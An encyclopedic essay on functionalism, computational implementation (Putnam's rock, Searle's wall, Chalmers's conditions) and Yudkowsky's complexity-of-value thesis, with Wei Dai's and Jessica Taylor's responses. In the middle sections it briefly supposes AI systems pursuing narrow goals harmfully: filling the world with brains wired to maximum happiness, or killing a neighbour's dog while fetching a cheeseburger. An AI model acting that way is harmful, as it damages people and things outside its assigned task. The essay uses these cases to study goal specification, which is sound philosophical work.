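# Complexity of value and arbitrary choices about what counts morally

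## Why the choice of what to count matters

Complexity of value is the thesis that no short description captures what is valuable. It usually concerns the variety of things people care about, such as friendship, knowledge and fairness. It also matters to people who believe that moral value depends on which computations the world contains. They need a way to tell which physical objects run a computation, which computation each object runs, and how many times it runs. There is no agreed rule for this, and some of the choices involved in writing one seem arbitrary. Ethicists and philosophers of mind disagree about whether people who already expect value to be complicated can accept such choices more easily than others can. The dispute starts from functionalism, a theory of what mental states are.

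### From minds to computations

Functionalism is the view that what a system does determines its mental states, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to make a creature anxious, believe that its body is harmed, and want the feeling to stop. It also causes wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents it. In humans, a certain kind of neural activity may play this role. If a silicon state plays it in a Martian, the Martian is also in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares memories to mousetraps. Anything that stores information for later use counts as a memory, just as anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap.

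A mental state's role includes more than outward behaviour. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, so a functionalist has to describe each mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the machine table from computer science to do this. Each entry has the form "in state S, on input I, go to state S′ and produce output O", and in Putnam's preferred version the entries give probabilities instead of fixed outcomes. Most later functionalists dropped the table because its states are states of the whole machine at once, and they define mental states through an entire psychological theory instead. Many theories of mind kept the idea that the relevant organisation is computational, though a functionalist can reject it.

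If suffering consists in running a certain computation, and suffering matters whoever undergoes it, as most people think, then that computation matters wherever it runs. Brian Tomasik reaches a similar conclusion in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, using a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. Surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that behave exactly like them. Her thinking and behaviour never change, and when she wakes she cannot tell which kind of neuron she has. Tomasik infers that the material matters little compared with the algorithm. However, his concern does not extend to everything that acts like a person. He thinks a robot that finds each of its responses in a gigantic lookup table is probably not conscious, because it never goes through the intermediate steps.

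Tomasik also claims that the question of which things can suffer, unlike the question of which things have mass, has no well-defined answer, so people have to choose what they mean by "suffer." Many functionalists would dispute this. A functionalist who believes there is a fact about who suffers doesn't have to make that choice, but she still has to explain which objects run the computations that she takes suffering to be.

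### Computations and interpretations

In mathematics, a computation consists of a set of states and a rule for moving between them, often in response to inputs. This definition doesn't refer to anything physical. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that it runs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* treats it as a problem separate from the mathematics. Egan (2012) quotes Chalmers's statement of the key idea, which is that someone groups the physical states of a system into types and pairs the formal states of the computation with them. Such a mapping from physical states to computational states is called an interpretation. Under the simple mapping account, the most permissive account of implementation, an object runs a computation as long as its physical states follow one another in the order the rule gives for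 the computational states paired with them.

Even a park bench can be interpreted as running a simple machine. Suppose the machine has two states, A and B, and one rule: from A, go to B whatever the input. Suppose also that "state A" means everything that happens to the bench before noon, and "state B" means everything that happens to it afterwards. Under this interpretation, the bench runs the machine by passing from A to B at noon. Rain or a kick would not have stopped it, since the machine moves to B on any input. The example adapts one on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, which applies to any physical process and any dividing moment.

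The same method works for slightly more complex machines. A rock in the morning sun warms by three degrees, one degree at a time, which gives four temperatures. If we read the first and third as 0 and the second and fourth as 1, the rock has produced the sequence 0101, as would a machine that alternates between two states.

The same method works for more complex machines, but the interpretation gets longer. *Reducing Suffering* works through the case of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, with three squares of tape in use. Five numbers describe its condition at any moment: the three symbols, the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. An observer can match these to the positions of five gas molecules at three moments. At the first moment, the observer stipulates that the exact position of one molecule means "the third square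 holds a 0", and gives the other four positions meanings that match the rest of the machine's starting condition. After the molecules have moved, the observer assigns new meanings to match the machine's next condition, and does the same at the third moment. The gas has then passed through every condition of the machine in the right order, but the observer had to know in advance what the machine would do in order to assign the meanings.

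Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a critic of functionalism, raises the moral version of this puzzle with a bag of popcorn. When someone shakes the bag, the kernels pass through a vast series of arrangements. Suppose we had a complete record of the states a person's brain goes through under torture, and we paired the first arrangement with the first brain state, the second with the second, and so on to the end. Under that interpretation the bag has simulated a mind in agony, though under another it has simulated a sleepy cat. Johnson asks whether the person holding the bag has tortured anyone, and he takes the lack of a clear answer as a reason to define value in physical terms instead. The general worry is older than his example. John Searle claimed that a big enough wall runs any program, and Putnam came to argue that every ordinary open system runs every finite automaton.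 *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) rejects Putnam's argument.

The popcorn example is useful even to someone who finds it silly. Hardly anyone believes that a bag of popcorn suffers, but it is harder to give a reason for excluding the bag that would not also exclude a brain.

### Four choices

*Reducing Suffering* describes functionalism as a view that "maps from physics to computations to moral value". Applying it to actual objects requires answering four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

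The first question is whether an object computes anything. The bench, the rock and the popcorn all do on the simple mapping account. Excluding them requires a validity condition, a requirement that a system and an interpretation must meet before the system counts as running a computation. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value*, a philosophy research agenda, lists as open questions how far such conditions would narrow the range of physical things that can be conscious, and whether they might even exclude a detailed computer simulation of a human brain.

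Even if we agree that an object computes something, we still have to decide which computation it runs. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, it computes OR, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The wiring is the same in both cases, and neither reading is longer or stranger than the other. Tomasik, who borrows the AND/OR example from the philosopher Mark Bishop, raises the moral version of the problem with a video-game character that runs away when shot. The natural reading is that being shot is bad for the character, but we could also say that it enjoys being shot and runs to space the bullets out and savour each one. Tomasik finds the second reading far more strained, as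 most people would, but the gate shows that alternative readings aren't always strained.

Another choice is how to count instances of a computation. Tomasik discusses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a brain built of conducting wires. While the brain is running, someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire, so that current can't cross between the halves. There are now two thinner brains carrying out the same steps at the same time. Many people deny that the amount of experience has doubled, since the brain would not have noticed the insulator going in. Bostrom thinks that something important has happened. Deciding the case requires a counting rule, which specifies how many instances of a computation, or how many minds, a system contains. It is unclear what such a rule should count. *Mind and Value* distinguishes the number of subjects who undergo an experience from the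 number of experiences, and discusses how to weigh the two when subjects overlap.

The last issue is moral weight, which is how much a moral patient (a being that matters morally for its own sake), or one of its experiences, counts relative to others. Suppose honey bees have pleasant and unpleasant experiences. The Global Priorities Institute asks whether those experiences might span only a fraction of the human range of intensity, and whether the number of neurons that process pleasure and pain is good evidence about this. It also asks whether a pain's duration should be measured by clock time or by how long it seems to last. The two could differ enormously for a mind that runs much faster or slower than a human brain.

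A made-up example shows how the choices combine to give the same wires different values. Suppose a minute of some pain in a human brain has a value of −10, and the wire brain, with the insulator in place, appears to go through the same minute. If the wires fail the validity condition, the value is 0. If they pass it and the natural reading is correct, the value is −10 for one instance and −20 for two. If each instance has only a tenth of a human's weight, −20 becomes −2. If the correct reading were instead one on which the pain is an equal pleasure, the negative values would become positive.

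### Arbitrary, complex and vague

People who object to a choice about what to count often call it arbitrary when they mean that the rule behind it is complicated or has unclear boundaries. Arbitrariness, complexity and unclear boundaries are separate objections, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

A choice is arbitrary if the moral verdict depends on it but no independent reason favours one option over another. Wanting the verdict that an option delivers does not count as an independent reason. For example, a rule might count a system as a moral patient only if it passes through at least 1,000,000 states per second, which would exclude a system that passes through 999,999. There may be a good reason to require some minimum speed, but it is hard to imagine one for setting the minimum at 1,000,000 rather than 999,999, so the rule is arbitrary even though it is short and precise.

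A complex rule takes a long time to state, but it need not be arbitrary. Hospital rules for the dose of a drug may run to many pages, with separate provisions for age, body weight, kidney function and other medicines, and a pharmacologist may be able to give a reason for every line. A long rule can also be a collection of arbitrary clauses, so calling a rule complex defends it only if such reasons exist.

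A principle is vague when it has borderline cases, and removing the vagueness often means accepting some arbitrariness. "Children need special protection" is a well-motivated principle, but childhood does not end at a precise second. Lawmakers who need a sharp line choose a birthday, and the exact day is arbitrary within limits even though the principle behind it is not. Similarly, if the insulator slides gradually into the wire brain, a rule that counts separate brains may give no definite answer halfway along, and anyone who insists on an answer will have to name a fraction.

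Of the three properties, complexity has a standard mathematical measure. The description length of a thing, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. A program of a few dozen characters can print a string of a million binary digits that repeats "01" half a million times. If the string instead records a million tosses of a fair coin, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 digits shorter than n, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 digits. Changing the language changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No general procedure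 finds the shortest program for every string, so in practice people can prove an upper bound on a description length but seldom its exact value.

An interpretation also has a description length, which *Reducing Suffering* suggests measuring by the shortest program that, given a full description of the physical system, outputs the matching states of the computation. For the bench, this program is tiny because it only has to print A if the time is before noon and B otherwise. For the popcorn, it is very long because the tumbling of the kernels has nothing to do with the tortured brain. The program must in effect contain the whole history of that brain, or the means to generate it, and could produce the same output without using the description of the popcorn.

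Description length does not measure arbitrariness. The million-states rule is arbitrary but fits on one line, and a long set of dosing rules can have the same description length as a long record of coin tosses, even though only the dosing rules have reasons behind them.

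## The complexity-of-value view and its extension to what counts

The complexity-of-value view, as Eliezer Yudkowsky states it in *Complexity of value*, is that an AI's goals would have to contain a great deal of information for the AI to do the right thing. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, assumes that a programmer has to finish the goals in advance and that the AI can't learn anything more from people afterwards. Under those conditions, he says, an AI with goals short enough to fit in a few lines of code would act badly.

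### Yudkowsky's thesis

Yudkowsky claims that, with feasible and acceptable methods of building AI, nobody can reliably find a short specification of object-level goals that would lead an AI to achieve enough of the value available. An object-level goal names the thing to bring about, such as happiness or diamonds. "Find out what people want and help them get it" is not an object-level goal, because it leaves the AI to work out what to bring about. In a reply to a reader of Arbital's *Complexity of value*, another copy of the article, Yudkowsky explains that he meant to exclude such indirect goals. His claim therefore leaves open the possibility that a short rule for learning values might work.

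The words "feasible and acceptable" matter if one takes description length literally. Yudkowsky imagines a very simple machine, with perhaps a hundred states, that finds human values by re-running evolution, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turns out like humanity. If such a machine is possible, the strict description length of human value is small, because description length doesn't depend on how long the program takes to run. Yudkowsky excludes the machine because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would wrong the species it created. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* says more simply that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, and makes no such exception. This simpler claim could therefore be false even if Yudkowsky's is true.

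The complexity-of-value thesis goes beyond what Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent agent can have any goal, even making paperclips. If orthogonality were the only difficulty, and goodness had a short definition, someone could solve the problem by giving the agent that definition as its goal.

Yudkowsky contrasts ethics with factual reasoning. Humans evolved abilities for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and later used the same abilities to predict the motions of the planets and launch rockets. He thinks this was possible because good factual reasoning has a small core, a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. He thinks ethics has no such core, so an AI that handled three kinds of moral problem well might still fail on a fourth that was unlike them.

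He adds that value is fragile. If 1,000 bytes described worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. The LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a friend's phone number, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the friend. But a long description isn't necessarily fragile. A detailed street map takes a lot of information to store and is still useful with one street missing.

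### Frankena's list and the future without boredom

Yudkowsky starts his case with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, fair distribution, freedom, peace, achievement, novelty and a good reputation. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) cites Frankena's *Ethics*.

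Yudkowsky answers the objection that people want most of these things because they lead to happiness. He imagines an agent that wants only happiness and has enough power to choose any means to it. A weak agent with the same goal might give people a little more freedom, since freedom tends to make them happier. A powerful one would produce a huge number of brains fixed at maximum happiness and would have no reason to provide freedom. Anyone who thinks this outcome leaves out something important must value freedom, or something else on the list, as more than a means to happiness.

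The best-known example is a future shaped by people or machines that keep every human value except boredom, the one that makes us tire of repetition. LessWrong Wiki describes the result as individuals who replay one optimal experience for all eternity. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do the most damage, and claims that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value.

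Some readers objected that any intelligent agent would have something like boredom, because trying new things is a good way to find better ones. Yudkowsky replied that an efficient agent would explore only until it had found the best available experience, and would then use all its remaining resources to repeat it. Human boredom continues even when exploring no longer helps find better experiences, so it can't be just a by-product of efficiency.

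This is a good argument that happiness isn't the only thing people value, but it doesn't show that a description of what they value must be long. "Produce happy moments, but count each kind only once" is a short rule. The length would have to come from the details. For instance, Yudkowsky notes that nobody would want to get bored with breathing, so the rule has to specify which repetitions are bad and how much two moments must differ to count as different kinds.

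He uses an imaginary conversation to show how the details pile up, though he admits it's a bad example. A programmer asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the programmer corrects it, the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each correction adds something that the AI couldn't have inferred from the earlier ones.

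Yudkowsky also argues more generally that no clever principle will generate all these details, because most long strings have no short description. However, that fact concerns strings chosen at random, such as records of coin tosses. A table of planetary positions is also long, but a few laws of motion generate nearly all of it. To apply the argument to human values, we need some reason to think they are more like coin tosses than like planetary positions.

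Evolution may give us a reason to think that no simple theory of human values exists. LessWrong Wiki argues that natural selection turned the pressures on our ancestors into separate psychological drives, which persist whether or not they still help anyone reproduce. Nothing in this process would have made the drives reducible to one another. This is the most important part of the case, because without it the list and the examples show only that nobody has found a simple theory yet.

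### Several goods, long descriptions and missing reasons

"Value is complex" can mean that there are several ultimate goods, that a description of what is good must be long, or that some details of what is good have no further reason behind them. People often treat these as the same claim, but each can be true without the others.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several ultimate goods, and value monism is the view that there is only one. Jeremy Bentham, who tried to reduce all value to pleasure, was a monist. The number of ultimate goods doesn't determine how long a theory of value must be. If the only goods were pleasure and knowledge, and both had brief definitions, a pluralist's whole theory might fit on a page. But a monist who thinks that only worthwhile happiness matters may need every correction in Yudkowsky's conversation to define it.

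In 2005 and 2006, Tomasik thought ethics meant maximising happiness and minimising suffering, and that the only difficulty was measuring them. When he began to ask which computations he cared about, he found he also had to decide how much different parts of a brain count, whether brain size matters, and how abstract a simulation can be and still count. He concluded that ethics is complicated even for someone who cares only about happiness and suffering.

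A separate claim is that some details have no further reason. A long set of rules can have a reason for every line. The rules for drug doses do, and those reasons come from a few goals, such as curing the patient, and many facts about human bodies. Yudkowsky, however, claims that the goals themselves consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. If so, no short principle can justify all of them, and either each has its own reason or some have none.

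Every theory rests on some claims it can't give reasons for. *Rationality Reading Group*, a set of summaries of Yudkowsky's essays, describes his view that people who question their own ways of thinking must use those same ways of thinking to answer. Similarly, Bentham couldn't give a further reason why pleasure is good. But most people can accept "suffering is bad" without a reason, while hardly anyone would accept "systems that pass through fewer than 1,000,000 states per second don't count" without one. Frankena's list is good evidence that there are several goods and some evidence that their description is long, but it is little evidence that we should accept unexplained details as fine as a numerical threshold.

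None of these claims implies that complexity is itself valuable. "Make the universe as complex as possible" is a very short rule. If complexity means description length, the rule favours a universe of random noise over one with people in it. A person with a complex theory of value might care mostly about simple things, such as quiet afternoons.

### Wei Dai's challenge

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory and ethics, accepts that human motives are complicated but doubts that human values must be. People don't endorse every tendency evolution gave them. A man with Tourette's syndrome who curses at random need not value cursing, and a gambler may wish she found it easier to stop. A person's real values might be those she would hold in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting her intuitions and principles until they fit together. If so, Dai suggests, much of the apparent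 variety in her values might turn out to be mere behaviour, which she would discard.

When someone asked whether he would give up boredom, Dai said it was at least plausible that he might. He has the emotion but sees no clear reason to turn it into a preference. When he asks himself why an endlessly repeated future seems bad, he finds a dislike of things that look too easy, and behind that a wish to show others that he likes a challenge. He doesn't want to base his values on that wish. He also thinks the burden of proof lies on the other side, because a person needs reasons to turn an intuition into a preference, not only reasons to drop a preference.

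One respondent argued from probability that very few possible value systems are simple and evolved brains are full of accidental detail, so expecting human values to have a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that the detail matters only if it is relevant to what people value. A third commenter added that some large classes of things, including much of mathematics, tend to be simple. The probability argument seems to assume that most of the detail would survive reflection, which is what Dai is questioning.

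Another respondent said even an AI that only fetches cheeseburgers needs to know a lot about people, or it might kill the neighbour's dog for meat. Dai doubted this and suggested giving the AI a goal that penalises any significant effect outside a certain area, apart from the arrival of a cheeseburger. He also thought what he really wants could be simpler than the instructions for doing a particular job without side effects. If he's right, Yudkowsky's thesis could be true of many practical tasks and give us little information about ultimate value.

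Another reply noted that even utilitarianism, which most people regard as one of the simplest moral theories, leaves many choices open. A utilitarian still has to decide whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether storing a bigger number in a computer's memory could make a being ten times more valuable, whether to use total or average welfare, and how to compare infinite populations. Dai objected that this would make all values complex, without showing that human values are much more complex than those of a pleasure maximiser. The respondent was indeed more confident that all values are complex than that evolution made human values especially so. But the respondent expected the desire for varied experience to survive reflection, because people who have it want to keep it. The respondent also thought this desire hardly more arbitrary than a hedonism precise enough to answer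 all those questions. Someone else pointed out that many beliefs also make the people who hold them want to keep them, which is little reason to do so.

Dai's challenge succeeds against the claim that everyone's values must be complex. A person with a strong intuition that morality is simple might reflect for years and end up caring only about pleasure. She would still have to decide whether copies count twice, but her theory could be short even if it contained many arbitrary choices like this one. Twenty such questions with two possible answers each would allow more than a million theories, yet once the questions were written down, twenty binary digits would be enough to pick one out.

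### How realists and anti-realists read the thesis

Dai's argument depends on what counts as a person's real values. Yudkowsky concedes that no one can establish his thesis for certain without a well-specified metaethics, a theory of what moral claims are about.

Moral realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For them, complexity of value is a claim about those truths, and human psychology is at best indirect evidence for it. The evolutionary explanation of why people have many drives doesn't explain why the moral truth would have many parts. A realist might expect the truth to be simple, as physicists often expect of the laws of nature. If she accepts that it contains unexplained details, she has to explain how anyone could discover them, since no general principle would lead from the known details to the unknown ones.

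For anti-realists who think value depends on people's attitudes, the thesis is largely a claim about those attitudes. The complexity of the brain is then more direct evidence for the thesis, provided Dai is wrong about how much of that complexity reflection would remove. An unexplained detail is also less mysterious, because it may just be a fact about what someone cares about. The drawback is that people may care about different things, and Dai thinks reflection tends to drive people with different intuitions further apart.

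The LessWrong Wiki treats moral claims as true or false claims about a definite subject, but denies that every intelligent being would find the truths motivating. On this view, an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't disagree with people about morality or about which action makes the most paperclips; they are motivated by different things. This answers the objection that a complex morality must be unreal because some minds would ignore it, but leaves open whether all humans are talking about the same subject.

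The same gap affects how much agreement to expect. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. A realist can hope for this even if value is complex, though people would have more ways to get it wrong. An anti-realist first has to say whose values determine whether a view is accurate.

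### From what is good to what counts

In a reply to Johnson, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor extended the complexity-of-value view to the question of which computations a physical system implements. Johnson had used his bag of popcorn to argue that there is no principled way to answer this question. Taylor suggested a rule that might exclude the popcorn, based on how a system would have behaved if the computation had gone differently. She said she wouldn't be too troubled if no simple rule worked, because she already accepts that human value is complex and could accept the same about human judgements of whether a system implements a computation. She denied Johnson's charge that this would make her view inconsistent.

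Taylor said she could accept these judgements being complex, but she did not argue that they are. She thought it made sense to keep looking for a simple rule, and that a simple unifying theory of consciousness was more likely than a simple theory of ethics.

Tomasik goes further and thinks that people choose what to count as suffering. In principle they could choose anything, but he says that most of us feel obliged to apply "regularity conditions" to our concern. For example, two things that differ only in trivial ways should receive similar concern. It seems wrong to him to treat two minds very differently unless they are very different.

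This condition excludes some arbitrary rules, such as a sharp minimum of 1,000,000 states per second. Tomasik imagines removing a human brain's capacities one at a time until what remains matters no more than a rock. If no single removal makes a large difference, moral concern has to fade gradually. But the condition doesn't determine how quickly it fades. Tomasik suggests, in numbers he says he made up, that a dog might matter half as much as a human, a chicken a quarter as much and an insect 1/150 as much. A much steeper decline could also satisfy the condition. We also can't apply the condition without deciding which differences are trivial, which requires some view about what matters in a mind.

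### Does the extension follow?

The extension is easiest to defend if Tomasik is right that we choose what counts as suffering. Judgements about which systems suffer and what makes a life go well would then both come from human attitudes. He compares judgements about suffering to the output of a neural network, which might add a certain number of points each for having eyes, being able to scream and having desires. Anyone who thinks that evolution left us with complicated tastes in friendship and beauty should expect our judgements about suffering to be complicated too.

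There is also some direct evidence, because simple definitions of a mind that matters tend to fail in the same way as simple definitions of happiness. Suppose a being matters if it reflects on its own emotions. Tomasik writes a two-line program that smiles if its "mood" variable reads "happy" and cries if it reads "sad". In a thin sense, the program consults its emotions before acting. If we also require it to imagine the results of its actions, Tomasik adds a function called "ImagineTakingAction" that only looks up a stored number. He also cites a 2007 paper, *Consciousness & the small network argument*, which found that many scientific theories of consciousness would allow a conscious brain with fewer than ten neurons. The natural response to each case is to add another requirement, which makes the definition longer.

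However, Dai's challenge applies here too. Tomasik suggests that we may care about complexity because we empathise best with minds as complex as our own. That may be a limit of human empathy that we would set aside on reflection, just as a person might set aside her greater sympathy for attractive people. Someone who did so could keep a simple definition and accept that very simple programs matter a little. Tomasik warns that she would then find things that matter all over the physical world, but this unwelcome consequence doesn't refute her view.

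The extension is much harder to justify if there is a fact about who suffers that doesn't depend on what we care about. A person's taste in food may be too complicated to write down, but the test for salt in a dish could still be simple. A realist about consciousness can likewise agree with everything Yudkowsky says about friendship and novelty and still expect a short law that specifies which systems are conscious. Johnson made a related point with the history of electromagnetism. In the early 1800s people had only rules of thumb about it, and if Michael Faraday had been content with them, he would not have looked for the theory that unified them. Johnson admits that consciousness may not be like electromagnetism, but we can't infer whether it is from the complexity of human values.

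Even for an anti-realist, judgements about what is good for someone differ from judgements about who counts morally. If Ana's good life involves a complicated mixture of music, solitude and argument, that complexity comes from Ana, and it is a reason to treat her differently from Ben. But a complicated rule for deciding whether Ana counts at all gets its complexity from whoever is judging her. People's complexity therefore explains why what is good for them is complicated, but it doesn't by itself explain why the test for who counts should be complicated too.

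A supporter of the extension could answer that consciousness was on Frankena's list from the start, so a theory of value already has to say what it is. Yudkowsky treats it this way. In his example of a small omission that ruins everything, an AI understands every part of a good life except that someone has to be conscious to live it. But this answer makes the lack of a simple rule more worrying. Taylor expected that a complete account of which computations matter would take practically infinite effort, but that better and better approximations would capture a lot of moral value. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky says, an approximation might capture very little. An account that handled human brains and popcorn correctly but made mistakes about silicon copies of brains would do little harm if such copies were rare. It could get almost everything wrong if they made up most of the minds in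 the world.

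## The view that computation has objective minimum conditions

Some of these choices would disappear if there were already facts about which objects run which computations. An ethicist who wondered whether a bag of popcorn could suffer could find out that it doesn't meet the conditions for running a mind, instead of choosing a rule to exclude it. She would then need to use her judgement only for objects that do meet the conditions. Chalmers defends a view of this kind, claiming that the relation between an object and the computations it implements is "perfectly objective", and that very few objects implement anything complicated enough to be a mind. He was writing about the foundations of AI and cognitive science, not ethics. But if he is right, ethicists don't have to defend the conditions on implementation as part of a theory of value, whether or not they think value is complex.

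Chalmers arrived at his conditions by working out what was wrong with Putnam's argument that even a rock runs every finite automaton.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows each one. Putnam's argument, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), begins with automata that take no input. He assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings always affect it slightly.

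Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Putnam argues that a rock does the same between 12:00 and 12:07:

1. Divide the time into seven one-minute stages. Let s₁ stand for all the exact physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for all those in the second minute, and so on up to s₇. No exact state belongs to two stages, because none of them ever recurs.
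2. Define a physical state a, which the rock is in whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇. Define another, b, which it is in whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
3. Interpret a as A and b as B.

The rock passes through abababa, so under this interpretation it passes through ABABABA. The same method works for an automaton with a thousand states, since we can label the rock's stages in whatever order the automaton requires. If running the right automaton of this kind were enough to have a mind, every rock would have every such mind. Putnam, who had done much to develop functionalism, concluded that its computational version can't be the basis for a theory of the mind.

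Searle's 1990 argument is less detailed. He claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs Wordstar, a word-processing program of the time. A wall contains so many moving atoms that there should be some way to read 0s and 1s into them that matches the program. He concluded that computation depends on an observer and is not a physical property of anything. Chris Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, compares this to finding a book in the digits of π. He points out that someone using the wall to write a letter would need a new interpretation for each thing she typed. To find these interpretations, she would have to do nearly all the program's work herself.

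### Reliable transitions and unused rules

A natural objection to Putnam is that state a isn't a real physical state, only a list of unrelated ones. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and we would need an objective one if having a mind is an objective matter. He objects instead that the rock doesn't follow the automaton's rules, even though its history happens to match them.

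The rule "from A, go to B" concerns what would happen whenever the machine was in A. If someone had opened a window at 12:03 and let in a cold draught, the rock would have entered physical states that it never entered in the actual seven minutes, and Putnam's interpretation doesn't label those states. So being in a did not ensure that the rock would go to b. Putnam argued that it did, because someone who knew all the laws of nature could have predicted b from a. But his predictor also needs to know what will affect the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers says that this is cheating, since a prediction from the rock's present state can't depend on knowing what will disturb it later.

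An automaton may also have rules that a particular run never uses. Suppose we add states C and D to the example, with the rules "from C, go to D" and "from D, go to C". A run that starts in A never reaches C or D, so Putnam's method doesn't pair any physical state with them, and there is no fact about what the rock would do if it were in C. The rock has matched one run of the automaton, which is much easier than implementing the automaton. Similarly, a transcript of a chess game contains every move a chess program made, but it can't play chess.

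Chalmers therefore requires reliable transitions and an object that would follow every rule of the computation, including those this run doesn't use. When the unused rules concern other inputs, this second requirement is the counterfactual condition. Putnam had already objected that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of which possible worlds resemble ours. Chalmers replies that his condition requires state b to follow state a in all or nearly all circumstances, however the object came to be in a, and that this doesn't involve comparing worlds. Similarly, a law of gravity has to hold at times other than 12:00 to 12:07.

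These requirements also exclude the rock that warms in the morning sun and seems to produce 0101. In the evening, the rock would cool from the same temperature, so its transitions aren't reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that one temperature doesn't cause the next, because the sun warms the rock.

### A rock with a clock and a dial

Chalmers then found that a rock needs only two simple additions to meet both requirements. One is a clock, which he defines as any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. The other is a dial, which stays in whatever position someone puts it in. A mark on a rock can serve as a dial, and most objects probably already contain a process regular enough to serve as a clock.

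Take the automaton with four states, in which A and B alternate and C and D alternate. We can interpret the rock by combining the clock's state with the dial's position:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the rock goes through ABAB. If someone had set it to 2, the rock would have gone through CDCD. A draught makes no difference, because the clock keeps going. The rock now follows all four rules reliably, including the two it doesn't use. With more dial positions and a clock that never runs out, the same rock implements every automaton without inputs.

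Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the machine follows a fixed path until it reaches a loop. People, by contrast, would have acted differently in other circumstances. He says a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states that he goes through in his life without thinking.

Adding inputs makes the conditions harder to meet, but not as hard as one might expect. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and a second does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime, then prints 0 either way. If we add a dial and a log of every input to the first machine, each possible history of inputs leaves a different log, so we can label each log with the state the second machine would have reached after the same history. Chalmers shows that the first machine then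 meets his conditions for implementing the second, although it never tests whether a number is prime. If minds were automata of this kind, two people who behaved alike in all circumstances would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

### Why Chalmers requires separate parts

These tricks work because the automaton's states have no internal structure, so an interpretation can pair them with any states of the whole object. Chalmers replaces such automata with combinatorial-state automata. Each state of these machines is a list of values, one for each part, and the rules specify how the next value of each part depends on the present values of the others. An object implements the machine only if a separate physical region corresponds to each part and the rules hold for every combination of values.

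A machine with two parts shows the difference. Each part holds 0 or 1, and at every step each takes the other's previous value. If we treat the whole machine as an ordinary automaton, it has four states, of which 00 and 11 stay the same while 01 and 10 alternate. A rock with a clock and a dial implements that automaton easily, but implementing the version with separate parts is much harder. If the dial is the second part, it has to change its value when the first part differs from it, and a dial never changes by itself. If we instead treat each value as depending on the clock and the dial together, no separate region of the rock holds either value.

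The requirement becomes much harder to meet as the number of parts grows. A machine with 300 parts that each hold 0 or 1 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of values, and the object would have to respond correctly to all of them. A brain has billions of neurons. An object is very unlikely to meet that many requirements by luck, so Chalmers expects only objects with the right kind of internal organisation to meet them.

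Chalmers admits that his definition still allows some false implementations, in which every part keeps a record of the previous values of all the parts. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. A system that imitated a brain this way would outgrow the universe in less time than it takes to have a thought. These systems will never exist, but Chalmers wants a definition that excludes them. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each rule, and leaves the details for later work.

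He also describes the demand for separate regions as "somewhat arbitrary". Many computers use virtual memory, which moves a stored value from place to place, so no fixed region corresponds to it. But if we drop the demand altogether, combinatorial-state automata are as easy to implement as ordinary ones, and the constructions with the log and the dial work again. So we have good reason to require that the parts be independent in some way, but no reason yet to choose any exact standard of independence.

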